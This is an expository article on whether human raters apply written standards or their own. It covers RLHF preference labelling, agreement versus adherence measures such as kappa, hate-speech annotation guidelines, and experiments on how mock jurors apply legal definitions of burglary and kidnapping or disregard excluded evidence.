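# Whether human raters follow written labelling rubrics or revert to their own standards

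## What raters are asked to do and how to tell whether they followed the standard

A rater is anyone who judges items by a standard that someone else has set. Jurors are raters when a judge reads them the legal definition of a crime. Examiners who mark scripts against a scheme are raters too, as are data labellers who sort posts or chatbot answers by a company's guidelines. The definition, scheme or guideline is the *written standard*, which is called a *rubric* if it consists of listed criteria. A rater's *own standard* is the set of criteria they would use without it. Researchers in law, psychology, education and machine learning have studied how far raters apply the written standard and how far they revert to their own.

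Google, for instance, uses raters around the world to measure how well its search engine works. Their manual, *General Guidelines* (2024), includes a page from a humorous site whose visitors post photos with mouths drawn on them. Google concedes that the page "may seem pointless or strange", but a rater who gave it the lowest mark for that reason would be breaking the guidelines. Raters have to work out what a page is for and then judge how well it achieves that purpose. This page exists for humour or artistic expression, which Google counts as a beneficial purpose, and humour pages are not rated lower than encyclopedia pages just because of their type. Google also tells raters not to base ratings on personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views. *General Guidelines* (2025) repeats that rule word for word. A rater who marks the page down anyway has applied his or her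 own standard. The question is hard to study largely because a page that both standards favour would get the same mark whichever one the rater used.

### From a rater's label to a trained model

Chatbot developers depend on raters too. A language model trained only to predict internet text is as likely to continue a question with more text as to answer it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic remedy in three steps. Developers first train the model to answer questions. They then collect *preference labels*, each recording which of two or more answers a rater thought was better, and use them to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the chatbot more likely to produce high-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

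A preference label holds very little. For Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset of some 40,000 comparisons from the chip maker NVIDIA, three to five people judged each pair of answers. They chose one of six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or declared neither answer valid, and added a justification of 10 to 50 words. The reward model usually learns from the choice alone. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, set out the common assumption behind it, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$, then the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_0$ is

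$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give one half, and a large lead gives a probability near 1. Training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the labels.

That formula does not include the guidelines, so if raters prefer long answers that they should mark down under the guidelines, the fitted scores will reward length. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected problems that RLHF can cause, though raters may not be its only source.

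### Why a rater might depart from the standard

A rater whose label conflicts with the guidelines may not have understood them. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, in which workers earned one cent per comparison. Their instructions asked which answer better matched the "preference vector" (0.7071, 0.7071) over helpfulness and verbosity. The equal numbers mean that both qualities should get the same weight, but a worker unfamiliar with vectors would have to guess that. Many annotation projects train people to prevent such misreadings. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) describes the aim of training as closing the gap between the intended reading of the guidelines and the annotators' understanding, and argues that the need for training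 is itself evidence that the guidelines are deficient.

Other departures are only apparent, because the standard does not settle the case and the rater has to fill the gap. Buyl and colleagues take each principle in a list on its own and ask which of two answers it favours. There is *consensus* if at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, *conflict* if two principles favour different answers, and *indifference* if no principle favours either. For example, "Take an aspirin" does better on being helpful and "See a doctor" does better on referring to experts, so a rater who has both principles and no ranking of them can choose either answer without departing from the standard. Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles on two datasets of human safety labels, using the language model GPT-4o to judge which answer each principle favoured, and found conflict in 15 to 20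 percent of pairs. Adding a principle may break some ties, but it is also likely to create new conflicts.

Even when the standard covers the case, a rater can also read its words through their own concepts and sincerely believe they are applying it. The Mechanical Turk instructions defined "verbosity" as how *appropriate* an answer's length was. A worker who took the word in its everyday sense would have favoured padding and reported following the instructions. Similarly, a juror who has heard the legal definition of burglary may still compare the case with a picture of the typical burglary, which psychologists call a *prototype*. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) treats every preference label as a small act of interpretation. This applies even in cases of consensus, because somebody has to decide whether an answer is cruel before a principle against cruelty can favour the other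 one.

Sometimes a rater understands and accepts an instruction but cannot carry it out. This happens most easily when the instruction is to set something aside, such as a feeling, a suspicion or evidence already heard. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) cites work by Sap and colleagues in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labelling but did not definitively remove it.

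Sometimes a rater is able to apply the standard but chooses not to. A juror may think the law is unjust, or a labeller may think a company's policy is silly. Other labellers may have no objection to the policy but skip the guidelines because they aren't paid for the time it takes to read them.

Clearer wording helps a rater who misunderstood the rubric, and more rules help one who had a case it didn't cover. Neither does much for a rater who thinks a rule is wrong. All three can produce the same label, so the label alone may not show which problem a rater had.

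### Adherence, agreement and kappa

*Adherence* is how closely a rater's judgments match what the written standard requires, while *agreement* is how closely raters match one another, whether or not they follow the standard. Agreement is much easier to measure because it needs only two sets of labels and no correct answers, so it is tempting to use it as a stand-in for adherence.

Raw percentages of agreement mislead, because two people who label at random will often coincide. The usual correction is *kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

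$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two sets of labels match, and $p_e$ is the share that would match by chance, given how often each label occurs in each set. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. An analyst can also replace one rater's labels with the correct answers, and kappa then measures the other rater's adherence to the standard.

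Suppose 50 of 100 chatbot answers break a rubric, and two raters are asked to flag the ones that do. Both, perhaps without noticing, flag the 50 longest answers, and 25 of those break the rubric.

| | Breaks the rubric | Keeps to the rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 longest answers (both raters flag) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 50 shortest answers (neither rater flags) | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

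The raters match each other on every answer, so $p_o = 1$. Each flags half the answers, so by chance they would both flag a quarter and both pass a quarter, which makes $p_e = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$. Their kappa with each other is $(1 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 1$. Each rater matches the rubric on the 25 long answers that break it and the 25 short ones that follow it, so $p_o = 0.5$. Chance agreement is again 0.5, so each rater's kappa with the rubric is $(0.5 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0$, which means the raters follow the rubric no better than chance despite agreeing perfectly with each other.

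A high published kappa does not by itself show that raters followed the guidelines. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their preference labels, weighted to penalise large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels per item that agreed best and dropped items where even those three differed widely. They give this filtering, strict recruitment and quality control as reasons for the high figure. The 0.89 therefore describes only the labels they kept, and it would be the same if the raters who gave those labels had all shared a preference that the guidelines forbid.

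The opposite mistake is to measure "adherence" to a standard that the raters were never given. Buyl and colleagues found that human labels in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic went against a consensus of 21 principles 28.9 percent of the time, which they call arbitrariness. But they chose the principles themselves after the raters had finished, and GPT-4o decided what each principle favoured. When GPT-4o did the labelling, its labels went against the consensus less than 1 percent of the time, as one would expect, since it had also interpreted the principles. The 28.9 percent may be informative about the dataset, but it doesn't measure how often raters disobeyed an instruction.

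### Three tests of adherence

In the most direct test, the designers settle the correct labels for some items in advance (practitioners call these gold labels), mix those items in with the rest and count how often the rater gets them right. The choice of items determines what the test can miss. If the gold items in the example above were all either long answers that break the rubric or short answers that keep to it, both raters would score 100 percent. Something like this could easily happen in practice, because designers who want undisputed gold labels will look for clear cases, where the rubric and ordinary taste often lead to the same label. The designer who sets the gold labels is also a rater, and may have drifted from the rubric too.

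Researchers can give the same items to raters who have read the standard and to similar people who have not. If both groups produce the same labels, the raters may have ignored the standard, or the standard may match how people would have labelled the items anyway. A difference between the groups is also hard to interpret. For example, reading twenty pages on hate speech might make raters warier of flagging anything, which would change their labels even if they applied none of the criteria.

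The remaining test is to change the standard and see whether the labels change with it. Two groups judge the same items under different rules, and the researcher compares their labels on the items where the rules differ. The two raters in the example would fail, since they would flag the 50 longest answers under any rubric. This test is the hardest to pass by accident, but labels can shift in the right direction and still change much less than the new rule requires. Raters may also respond to a hint about what the researcher wants rather than to the wording. If nothing changes, the rewording may have been too slight to notice, or it may have affected the correct label for only a few items.

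None of these designs shows why a rater departed from the standard. A researcher needs additional evidence for that, such as the results of a comprehension quiz or the raters' own explanations. Explanations are weak evidence when a rater has misread a word without knowing it.

### Guidelines that invite a view and guidelines that prescribe one

All of this assumes that the raters were supposed to set aside their own standards, but often nobody has decided whether they were. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guidelines. Under *descriptive* guidelines, raters give their own views, and the resulting dataset works like a detailed survey of beliefs, which is what a researcher needs to study how opinions about hate speech vary. Under *prescriptive* guidelines, all raters are supposed to apply one stated view, which is what an engineer needs to build software that enforces a platform's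 content policy.

When two raters disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines themselves are faulty, and the project can fix the problem. Under descriptive guidelines, the disagreement may be what the project set out to record, or it may be a mistake, and there is no correct label to distinguish the two.

Many projects don't make clear whether raters should apply a written standard or their own judgement. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets on hate speech and abuse and could not classify two of them either way. One of the two, by Talat and Hovy, gave raters 11 fine-grained criteria, which looks prescriptive, but one criterion was whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Raters can only answer that by using their own idea of what is problematic.

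To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues ran an experiment with 60 crowd workers in the United Kingdom, randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The posts were deliberately hard, and each had split three earlier annotators two to one. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines to consult. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but had only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

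| Group | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The kappa here is Fleiss's version, for more than two raters. The first row shows why the correction for chance matters. Raters agreed 74 percent of the time, but working back through the formula puts chance agreement at about 67 percent, because one of the two labels was much more common than the other.

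Röttger and colleagues take the result to suggest that detailed guidelines can get people to apply a specified belief in place of their own. However, they measured agreement and did not report how often the labels matched what the guidelines required. Twenty people who skimmed the guidelines and adopted the same crude rule, such as "flag any slur aimed at a group", could have produced the same kappa. The prescriptive group's prompt also included instructions to judge objectively and disregard feelings about the post. The control group's prompt did not, so the groups differed in more than the guidelines. Adherence to the guidelines is still the most likely explanation for such a large increase in agreement on such contested posts.

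Raters in the control group, who received a one-sentence definition, agreed with each other no more than raters who received none, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with so little instruction tend to apply their subjective views. The definition relied on the word "abusive" without explaining it, so each rater had to decide what it meant.

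### When a departure is an error

Röttger and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of guideline should depend on the purpose of the dataset. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks why a developer should give any weight to what a rater thinks, and finds three possible answers in the RLHF literature.

On the *extension* model, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every answer themselves. A rater should give the label the designers would have given, and any departure from their standard is an error that the designers may simply overrule. Coyne puts OpenAI's InstructGPT here because its researchers said outright that they were aligning it to their own preferences. Strictly speaking, the rater must follow the designers' judgment, and the written rubric is only a guide to it. If the rubric is badly drafted, a rater may have to depart from its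 wording to give the label the designers intended.

On the *evidence* model, raters tell the designers something the designers do not already know. This may be a fact, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is correct. A rater then errs by getting the fact wrong, so a pharmacist who ignores a mistaken line in the guidelines gives better evidence than a colleague who follows it. Raters may instead provide evidence of what a community thinks, for instance about offensive language. In that case a rater errs by misreporting the community's view or, if the raters are a representative sample, by not giving an honest opinion. In both cases the instructions still set the question, so a rater who scores tone when asked about accuracy has supplied evidence about the wrong thing.

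On the *authority* model, raters help decide how the system should behave because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. Their judgment settles the matter, so disagreeing with the designers is not an error. However, a judgment about harm must still be a reasonable view of *harm*.

The three models also call for different checks. Checking raters against the designers' gold labels suits the extension model. Measuring agreement between raters makes sense under that model and when raters report facts, because in both cases there is one answer to converge on. It makes little sense when raters represent a divided public, and a developer who removes the dissenters from such a group loses the disagreement the group was meant to represent.

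Developers seldom tell raters which role they have. Anthropic came close in 2022, when its researchers wrote of helpfulness and harmlessness that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Raters given that freedom can hardly depart from a written definition. Coyne reads this as the evidence model because the researchers appealed to the wisdom of the crowd, but the sentence fits the authority model about as well. More often, he argues, developers ask raters whether an answer is harmful without saying whether that means harmful by company policy, by community standards or in the rater's own opinion. Different raters then answer different questions, which Coyne thinks may partly explain why agreement in RLHF is often low.

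Google's search raters must both rate by the guidelines and represent the cultural standards of their locale. Coyne holds that extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the designers themselves want to track what the community thinks, which seems to be the case here.

Coyne recommends that RLHF developers stop treating an answer's quality as one thing and collect separate labels for each aspect, using whichever model suits it. Raters can follow the designers' taste on tone, while facts about medicines call for people who know them. Coyne thinks representatives of the public should decide whether a chatbot takes a stance on who won the 2020 US election. A rater who ignored the company's guideline on tone would be making a mistake, but the same rater, acting as a representative of the public, could reject the company's view on the election question without making one.

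## Jurors given the legal definition of burglary

Jurors in most American courtrooms have little of the freedom that Coyne would give representatives of the public. Under California's standard instructions of 1970, the judge told them "you must follow the law as I state it to you". Maryland and Indiana were rare exceptions, where judges told jurors that they could acquit if a guilty verdict would be unjust. Jurors have far more freedom in judging the facts. Judges in Illinois told them to consider the evidence "in the light of your own observations and experience in life". A juror may therefore use what she knows about locks and houses to decide whether a man broke in, but she must use the legal definition of burglary, not her own, to decide whether that made him a burglar. In *When Prior Knowledge and Law Collide* (*Law and Human Behavior*, 1993), Smith tested whether people can do this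 and what might help them if they can't.

### What people think a robbery is

In studies published in 1991 as *Prototypes in the Courtroom*, the psychologist Vicki Smith first asked people to list the features of crimes such as assault, kidnapping and robbery. *Through the Eyes of Jurors* (Gordon, 2013) reports that for robbery, 75 percent of people wrote that the robber takes something of value, 73 percent that he is armed, and 31 percent that the crime happens in a home. The law defines robbery as taking property from a victim by force or the threat of force. The victim has to be there, but the property can be worthless, the robber can be unarmed, and the place does not matter. A man with a gun in his pocket who empties a house while the owners are abroad fits the lay description well but has not committed robbery.

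Smith then wrote short scenarios that each met the legal definition of its crime, so every defendant was legally guilty. Readers rated scenarios with many of the listed features as more typical. *Mock jurors*, research participants whose verdicts have no legal effect, also convicted more often in the typical scenarios. Some had heard the judge's definition of the crime and others had not, but the two groups' verdicts did not differ.

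The legal definition and the prototype call for different ways of deciding. The law gives a list of conditions, each of them necessary and all of them together sufficient. Let $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each be 1 if the prosecution has proved that element of the crime and 0 if it has not. The juror should convict only if

$$e_1 \times e_2 \times e_3 = 1.$$

On this view of categories, as Rosch and Mervis (1975) described it, everything that has the defining features belongs fully and equally. They argued that everyday categories work by family resemblance instead, which is why a robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does. In a simple version of the idea, a person adds up the features that a case shares with the prototype and convicts if the total is high enough:

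$$w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n \geq t.$$

$f_i$ is 1 if the case has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is how much that feature matters to the person's picture of the crime, and $t$ is the threshold for a guilty vote. In the legal formula, a single zero means an acquittal, and nothing outside the list counts. In the second formula, other features can make up for a missing one, and features the law ignores, such as a stolen television, add to the total. Someone who judges by resemblance will therefore acquit some guilty people whose crimes are atypical and convict some innocent people whose conduct looks like the crime. The 1991 studies tested only for wrongful acquittals.

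### Hal, Art and Roger

The first 1993 experiment tested for both errors. Eighty-five psychology students listened to a tape of a judge's instructions and gave verdicts on 12 short scenarios. The definition came from the standard Illinois instructions, which say a burglar is someone who "without authority, knowingly enters a building with intent to commit a felony therein". The judge added that the state must prove each of the three elements beyond a reasonable doubt, and that the verdict must be not guilty if the state fails to prove any one.

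In one scenario, Hal hears that the Andersons are going on holiday. He picks the lock on their back door at night, carries out the stereo, the video recorder and the television, and goes back for the jewellery. In another, Art has lost his job as a deliveryman and wants revenge. Early one Saturday he climbs through a window of his former employer's closed warehouse, spreads petrol and lights some rags, but the fire burns out without damaging anything. In a third, Roger sees a cassette recorder against a tree in a park, waits to see whether anyone comes for it, and takes it home.

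| Element | Hal | Art | Roger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly entered a building | Yes, the house | Yes, the warehouse | No |
| Without authority | Yes, he picked the lock | Yes, he no longer worked there and it was closed | Does not arise |
| Intending to commit a felony inside | Yes, theft | Yes, arson | Does not arise |
| Guilty of burglary | Yes | Yes | No |

Art steals nothing and does no damage, but the definition requires neither. Students rated how typical each scenario was of burglary on a seven-point scale. The four cases like Hal's averaged 6.0, and the two like Art's averaged 2.4. The other six scenarios were thefts and robberies without a break-in, like Roger's. An experienced trial attorney confirmed the correct verdict for all 12. Smith therefore had gold labels for cases where the written standard and the rater's own standard should lead to different answers.

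One group heard that the charge was burglary, along with general instructions about the presumption of innocence and reasonable doubt, but no definition. A second group heard the definition as well. Two more groups heard the definition with the word "burglary" removed, and had to name the crime either before or after giving their verdicts. The table gives the percentage of guilty votes. Perfect adherence would give 100, 100 and 0.

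| Group | Cases like Hal's | Cases like Art's | Cases like Roger's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definition | 99 | 22 | 77 |
| Definition | 100 | 39 | 11 |
| Definition without the name, named before verdicts | 99 | 69 | 10 |
| Definition without the name, named after verdicts | 100 | 65 | 15 |

In cases like Art's, the conviction rate was 39 percent among people who heard the definition of burglary, compared with 22 percent among those who didn't. With only about 20 people in each group, the difference could be chance. Most of the students who had just heard the three elements of burglary still acquitted men who met all of them.

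The jurors probably understood the facts. Smith asked 20 other students whether each defendant knowingly entered a building, whether he did so without authority and whether he intended to commit a felony. They answered yes to all three in 88 percent of the cases like Art's, about as often as in those like Hal's (93 percent). Each of these is a *feature question*, which asks whether something on the list is present. "Is Art guilty of burglary?" is a *rule question*, which leaves the rater to recall the list, check each item and combine the answers. The feature questions reminded the students of the elements, while the jurors had to remember them from a tape, so it is hard to tell whether the jurors forgot an element or remembered it and went with their picture of a burglar anyway. People can do the latter. A textbook chapter, *5.3 Theories of Concept Representation*, cites work by Allen and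 Brooks, who taught people a rule for sorting items, as evidence that similarity to well-remembered examples has a large effect on classification. Smith also checked whether Art's kind of crime simply seemed less wicked, but another 20 students rated the two kinds of burglary as almost equally heinous.

The definition did have a large effect on the thefts and robberies. Students without it convicted in 77 percent of these cases, presumably because many thought burglary meant stealing. Students with it convicted in only 11 percent. General caution can't explain the drop, because more cautious jurors would also have convicted fewer people like Art, and those convictions went up if anything. Smith, who had not expected this result, suggests that acquitting is easier because it takes only one missing element. A student who had learned only that burglars must enter unlawfully could have acquitted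 all the thieves and robbers.

But that student should also have convicted Art, since he climbed in through a window. Both figures make more sense if students added the legal requirement to their own belief that a burglar has to steal something. Roger then doesn't count as a burglar because he did not break in, and Art doesn't because he took nothing. Smith did not test this explanation directly, but the two groups who never heard the word "burglary" give it some support. Nearly half of these students called the crime "breaking and entering", which doesn't imply theft. They convicted in 82 percent of the cases like Art's, compared with 60 percent for students who chose other names, such as theft or robbery.

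### Withholding the name, warning jurors and correcting them

Smith had removed the word "burglary", hoping that people could not call up a prototype without the name of the crime. Students who heard the definition without the name did not do significantly better than those who heard it with the name, although the higher conviction rates for Art suggested that the change had worked. The label "breaking and entering" may also have helped only by chance. The other three experiments used kidnapping. Under Illinois law, a kidnapper secretly confines someone against their will, or moves them by force, threat or trickery, intending to do so.

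In a typical kidnapping, Ken offers a rich couple's young son an ice cream, ties him up in a motel room and demands $500,000. In an atypical one, drug dealers catch an investigator called Leon spying on them in their hideout and lock him in when he refuses to talk. Smith also wrote cases that only looked like kidnapping. In one, Neil, a divorced father, takes his daughter from her school playground to a basketball game on a weekend when she should be with her mother. This isn't kidnapping because he neither confines her secretly nor intends to.

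Each experiment used new students and the same eight scenarios. The table again gives percentages of guilty votes.

| Experiment and group | Cases like Ken's | Cases like Leon's | Cases like Neil's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Withholding the name (80 students)* | | | |
| No definition | 95 | 60 | 45 |
| Definition | 98 | 73 | 15 |
| Definition without the name, named before verdicts | 95 | 65 | 23 |
| Definition without the name, named after verdicts | 95 | 78 | 28 |
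| *Warning jurors (60 students)* | | | |
| No definition | 98 | 55 | 45 |
| Definition | 93 | 60 | 13 |
| Definition and warning | 93 | 65 | 10 |
| *Correcting beliefs (94 students)* | | | |
| No definition | 100 | 57 | 39 |
| Definition | 97 | 69 | 17 |
| Definition and corrections | 97 | 90 | 16 |

Withholding the crime's name made no reliable difference this time. More than 90 percent of the students who were not told the name worked out that the crime was kidnapping, and they convicted people like Ken more often than people like Leon. It made no difference whether they named the crime before or after giving their verdicts, so they had probably thought of the name as soon as they heard the definition. The gain in the burglary experiment therefore seems to have come from the label students happened to choose.

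The next experiment used a warning instead of concealment. Before giving the definition, the judge told one group not to base their verdicts on their own notion of kidnapping, and added "You must disregard how typical or atypical the facts sound". This group convicted in 65 percent of the cases like Leon's, compared with 60 percent for students who had heard only the definition, a difference Smith found was not significant. The judge had asked people to give up both their idea of the crime and their usual way of deciding, without telling them what was wrong with either. Someone who thinks that kidnapping *means* holding a person for ransom may not recognise that this is their own notion and that they could set it aside.

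In the last experiment the judge corrected the mistaken features, which Smith took from the lists that people had written in the earlier research, before giving the legal definition. The judge explained that many people believe kidnapping requires a ransom demand, but that it does not, and that it also does not require a motive of money, a child victim, a custody battle, or taking the victim somewhere else. Convictions in the cases like Leon's rose to 90 percent, significantly higher than in either of the other groups and no longer reliably different from the cases like Ken's. Students who heard the corrections voted guilty in the cases like Neil's as rarely as students who heard only the definition, so the corrections had not simply made them keener to convict.

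In every correction, the judge told jurors that some feature was *not necessary*. This would help if their mistake was to require other features as well as the legal elements, and that mistake would explain why the corrections helped with Leon but not with Neil. To help with Neil, the judge would have had to say that a custody dispute is not *enough*. However, the error rate in those cases was already so low that Smith could not tell whether the corrections would have reduced a higher one.

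The corrections also closely matched the test cases. The judge had just said that kidnapping does not require a child victim, a ransom demand or moving the victim, and Leon's case has none of these. Students may have revised their idea of kidnapping, or they may have checked each scenario against the judge's short list of corrections. Either would help a real jury whose case depended on one of the listed mistakes. A revised concept should also help with an unusual kidnapping that the judge had not anticipated, but Smith did not include such a case.

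The plain definition raised convictions for unusual crimes by 17 points in the burglary experiment and by 13, 5 and 12 points in the three kidnapping experiments. None of these increases was statistically significant, but four small increases together suggest a weak effect that groups of 20 or 30 were too small to detect. The corrections added another 21 points.

### Prior beliefs and the facts

In all four experiments the facts were clear, and participants only had to apply the law to them. Real jurors must first establish the facts from testimony they may have heard days earlier. Smith and Studebaker (1996), in *What Do You Expect?*, examined whether people's preconceptions of a crime also affect how they establish the facts.

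In the first study, 91 psychology students listened to a recorded description of a burglary. After ten minutes on another task, they answered a questionnaire in which some questions contained false details, some typical of burglaries and others not. Ten minutes later, a final questionnaire tested their memory. They were more likely to have absorbed a false detail if it was typical. In a second study, 18 students heard the recording but were not asked misleading questions, and their mistakes also tended to be typical of burglary. A third study, with a somewhat different procedure, found the same pattern.

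A juror could therefore apply the legal definition correctly and still reach the wrong verdict, because she remembers a more typical burglary than the one the witnesses described. Feature questions would not prevent this, because if she wrongly recalls that the defendant forced the door, she will confidently answer yes to "did he enter without authority?" Correcting her idea of burglary before the trial might help by changing what she expects to hear, but Smith and Studebaker did not try this.

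### Whether the results hold beyond the laboratory

Smith's jurors were introductory psychology students who read a paragraph about each case and decided alone. Older jurors may have different pictures of crime, and Smith notes that corrections for real trials would have to start from what people in the community believe. Deliberation could also help or hurt. One juror who remembered the elements of burglary could take the others through them, so that they asked whether each element was present instead of whether the case was burglary, but twelve people who share a picture of burglary might only make each other surer of it. The conviction rates are also less stable than they appear in the tables. There were only two cases like Art's, and their conviction rates ranged from 31 to 62 percent depending on the order in which students read the 12 cases, a larger difference than the definition produced.

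Other researchers have found similar resistance with other legal standards. Gordon describes a study by Finkel and Handel in which mock jurors given a legal test for insanity were no more likely to convict or acquit than those told to use common sense. Ogloff gave mock jurors one of two insanity tests and found no difference in verdicts, but comprehension of both tests was only about 30 percent, so the jurors may not have understood them. *Debunking Misconceptions* (Washington, 2012) summarises Spackman and colleagues' study of murder and manslaughter, in which different instructions changed the reasons jurors gave but not their verdicts.

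English and Sales, whose criticism Gordon also reports, object that Smith used standard court instructions without rewriting them in clear language, so jurors may have fallen back on their own ideas because they could not understand the judge's instructions. This seems unlikely for burglary, since the feature questions used almost the same words as the instruction and people answered them well. The objection is stronger for kidnapping, where the spoken definition set out three alternative versions of the crime in one long passage, while the corrections were in plain English. Smith accepts that plain wording may have helped the corrections succeed. But she had warned in 1991 that plain words bring their own problem, because "colloquial terms carry colloquial baggage".

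Washington's master's thesis comes closest to replicating the corrections, the part of these studies that most needs replication. In its experiment, 159 people read a summary of a killing, listened to a judge explain second-degree murder and voluntary manslaughter, and gave a verdict. Some heard standard instructions and others heard instructions that debunked common misconceptions. The debunking changed neither the verdicts nor how well people understood the law. The order of events may explain this failure. Smith's students heard the corrections before they read any cases, and Smith had cautioned that the method might work only in that order, because jurors who have already heard the evidence may have settled on a verdict. Washington's participants read the case first. They also had to choose between two related kinds of homicide rather than decide whether something was a kidnapping at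 all, so the thesis cannot show which difference mattered.

Corrections are also harder to write if people have several pictures of the same crime, because a judge who corrected only the most common one would not help jurors who had another in mind. Finkel and Groscup (1997), in *Crime Prototypes, Objective Versus Subjective Culpability, and a Commonsense Balance*, collected 600 stories about crimes and found three or four prototypes for each crime, mostly of extraordinary cases. Such pictures are not limited to students. Wiener, Richmond and colleagues (2002), in *The psychology of telling murder stories*, interviewed 76 citizens eligible for jury service and found at least three shared stories of first-degree murder.

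Reisberg, in *Defining Legal Concepts*, argues that people reason not only from a picture of a typical crime but also from an implicit theory of what the crime involves and why someone would commit it. Resemblance to a typical crime does not explain one of Smith's results well. In one innocent scenario, a married woman secretly leaves for Jamaica with her lover Craig. Students rated cases like Craig's about as untypical of kidnapping as cases like Leon's. Yet those who had heard no definition convicted in more than half of the cases like Leon's and in none of those like Craig's. They seem to have already known that a kidnapper's victim has to be unwilling, and on that point their own standard agreed with the law.

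## Jurors told to disregard evidence

Smith's students already had their own picture of kidnapping, and telling them to disregard it had little effect. In real trials, judges also tell jurors to disregard things they have heard. For example, a witness may let slip that the defendant has an old conviction, and the judge may agree with the defence lawyer's objection that the jury should not have heard it. The judge could declare a mistrial and start again with new jurors, but that is costly and courts are very reluctant to do it. Instead, the judge usually gives an *instruction to disregard*, which tells jurors to decide the case as if the witness had never said it. A *limiting instruction* is milder and lets jurors use the evidence for only one purpose. For example, they may consider a conviction when deciding whether the defendant is a truthful witness, but not when deciding whether he committed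 this crime.

Courts exclude evidence for two reasons, according to *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005). Some rules keep out evidence that would make verdicts less accurate, because jurors are likely to misread it or give it too much weight. Other rules keep out evidence that may be accurate, to protect something outside the trial. For instance, courts exclude what a client told her lawyer because people would otherwise be afraid to speak frankly to lawyers. A juror who only wants to reach the right answer has some motive to obey the first kind of rule, but may see no point in ignoring good evidence.

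Appeal courts generally presume that jurors obey instructions to disregard evidence. The US Supreme Court makes a few exceptions, such as for involuntary confessions, which it does not trust jurors to ignore. Many judges doubt the presumption, and Justice Robert Jackson called it "unmitigated fiction" in 1949. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes a case in which this doubt worked against the defendant. A Michigan court sentenced John Antonio Poole to life in prison when he was 18. His lawyer had not objected when the jury heard an inadmissible statement by Poole's uncle that implicated Poole. The appeals court excused the lawyer, reasoning that an instruction to disregard the statement would probably have drawn the jury's attention to it.

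### One wiretap and two reasons to ignore it

An experiment on these instructions needs at least three groups of mock jurors. One group never hears the disputed evidence, another hears it and may use it, and the last hears it and must disregard it. If $c_{\text{never}}$, $c_{\text{use}}$ and $c_{\text{told}}$ are the three conviction rates, the evidence adds $c_{\text{use}} - c_{\text{never}}$, and the instruction removes this share of the increase:

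$$\frac{c_{\text{use}} - c_{\text{told}}}{c_{\text{use}} - c_{\text{never}}}.$$

Perfect adherence gives 1, an instruction with no effect gives 0, and one that backfires gives a negative number.

Kassin and Sommers (1997), in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, included all three groups and split the last one in two. College students read a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, but in some versions the prosecution also had a recording of a telephone call in which he made incriminating statements to a friend. The defence objected, and the judge either admitted the recording or told jurors to disregard it. The judge's reason for excluding it was either that the police had recorded the call without a warrant or that the tape was too inaudible to determine what the men had said.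 Wistrich and colleagues report the conviction rates, and the last column is calculated from them.

| What the students learned about the recording | Guilty votes | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24% | |
| The judge admitted it | 79% | |
| The judge excluded it because the police had no warrant | 55% | 44% |
| The judge excluded it because it was inaudible | 24% | 100% |

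Both groups in the lower half of the table got the same ruling. If students had simply followed it, both groups would have convicted 24 percent of the time. Instead, they seem to have followed the *reason* for the ruling. An inaudible tape is no evidence that the man confessed, so even a juror who didn't care about judges' orders would ignore it, which makes that group's perfect score weak evidence of obedience. The missing warrant tests obedience better because the tape was just as informative as before, and the ruling was the only reason to ignore it. In that group, more than half of the tape's effect on convictions remained. The ruling may still have had some effect of its own, since convictions fell from 79 to 55 percent, although some students may also have trusted the police less once they knew they had no warrant.

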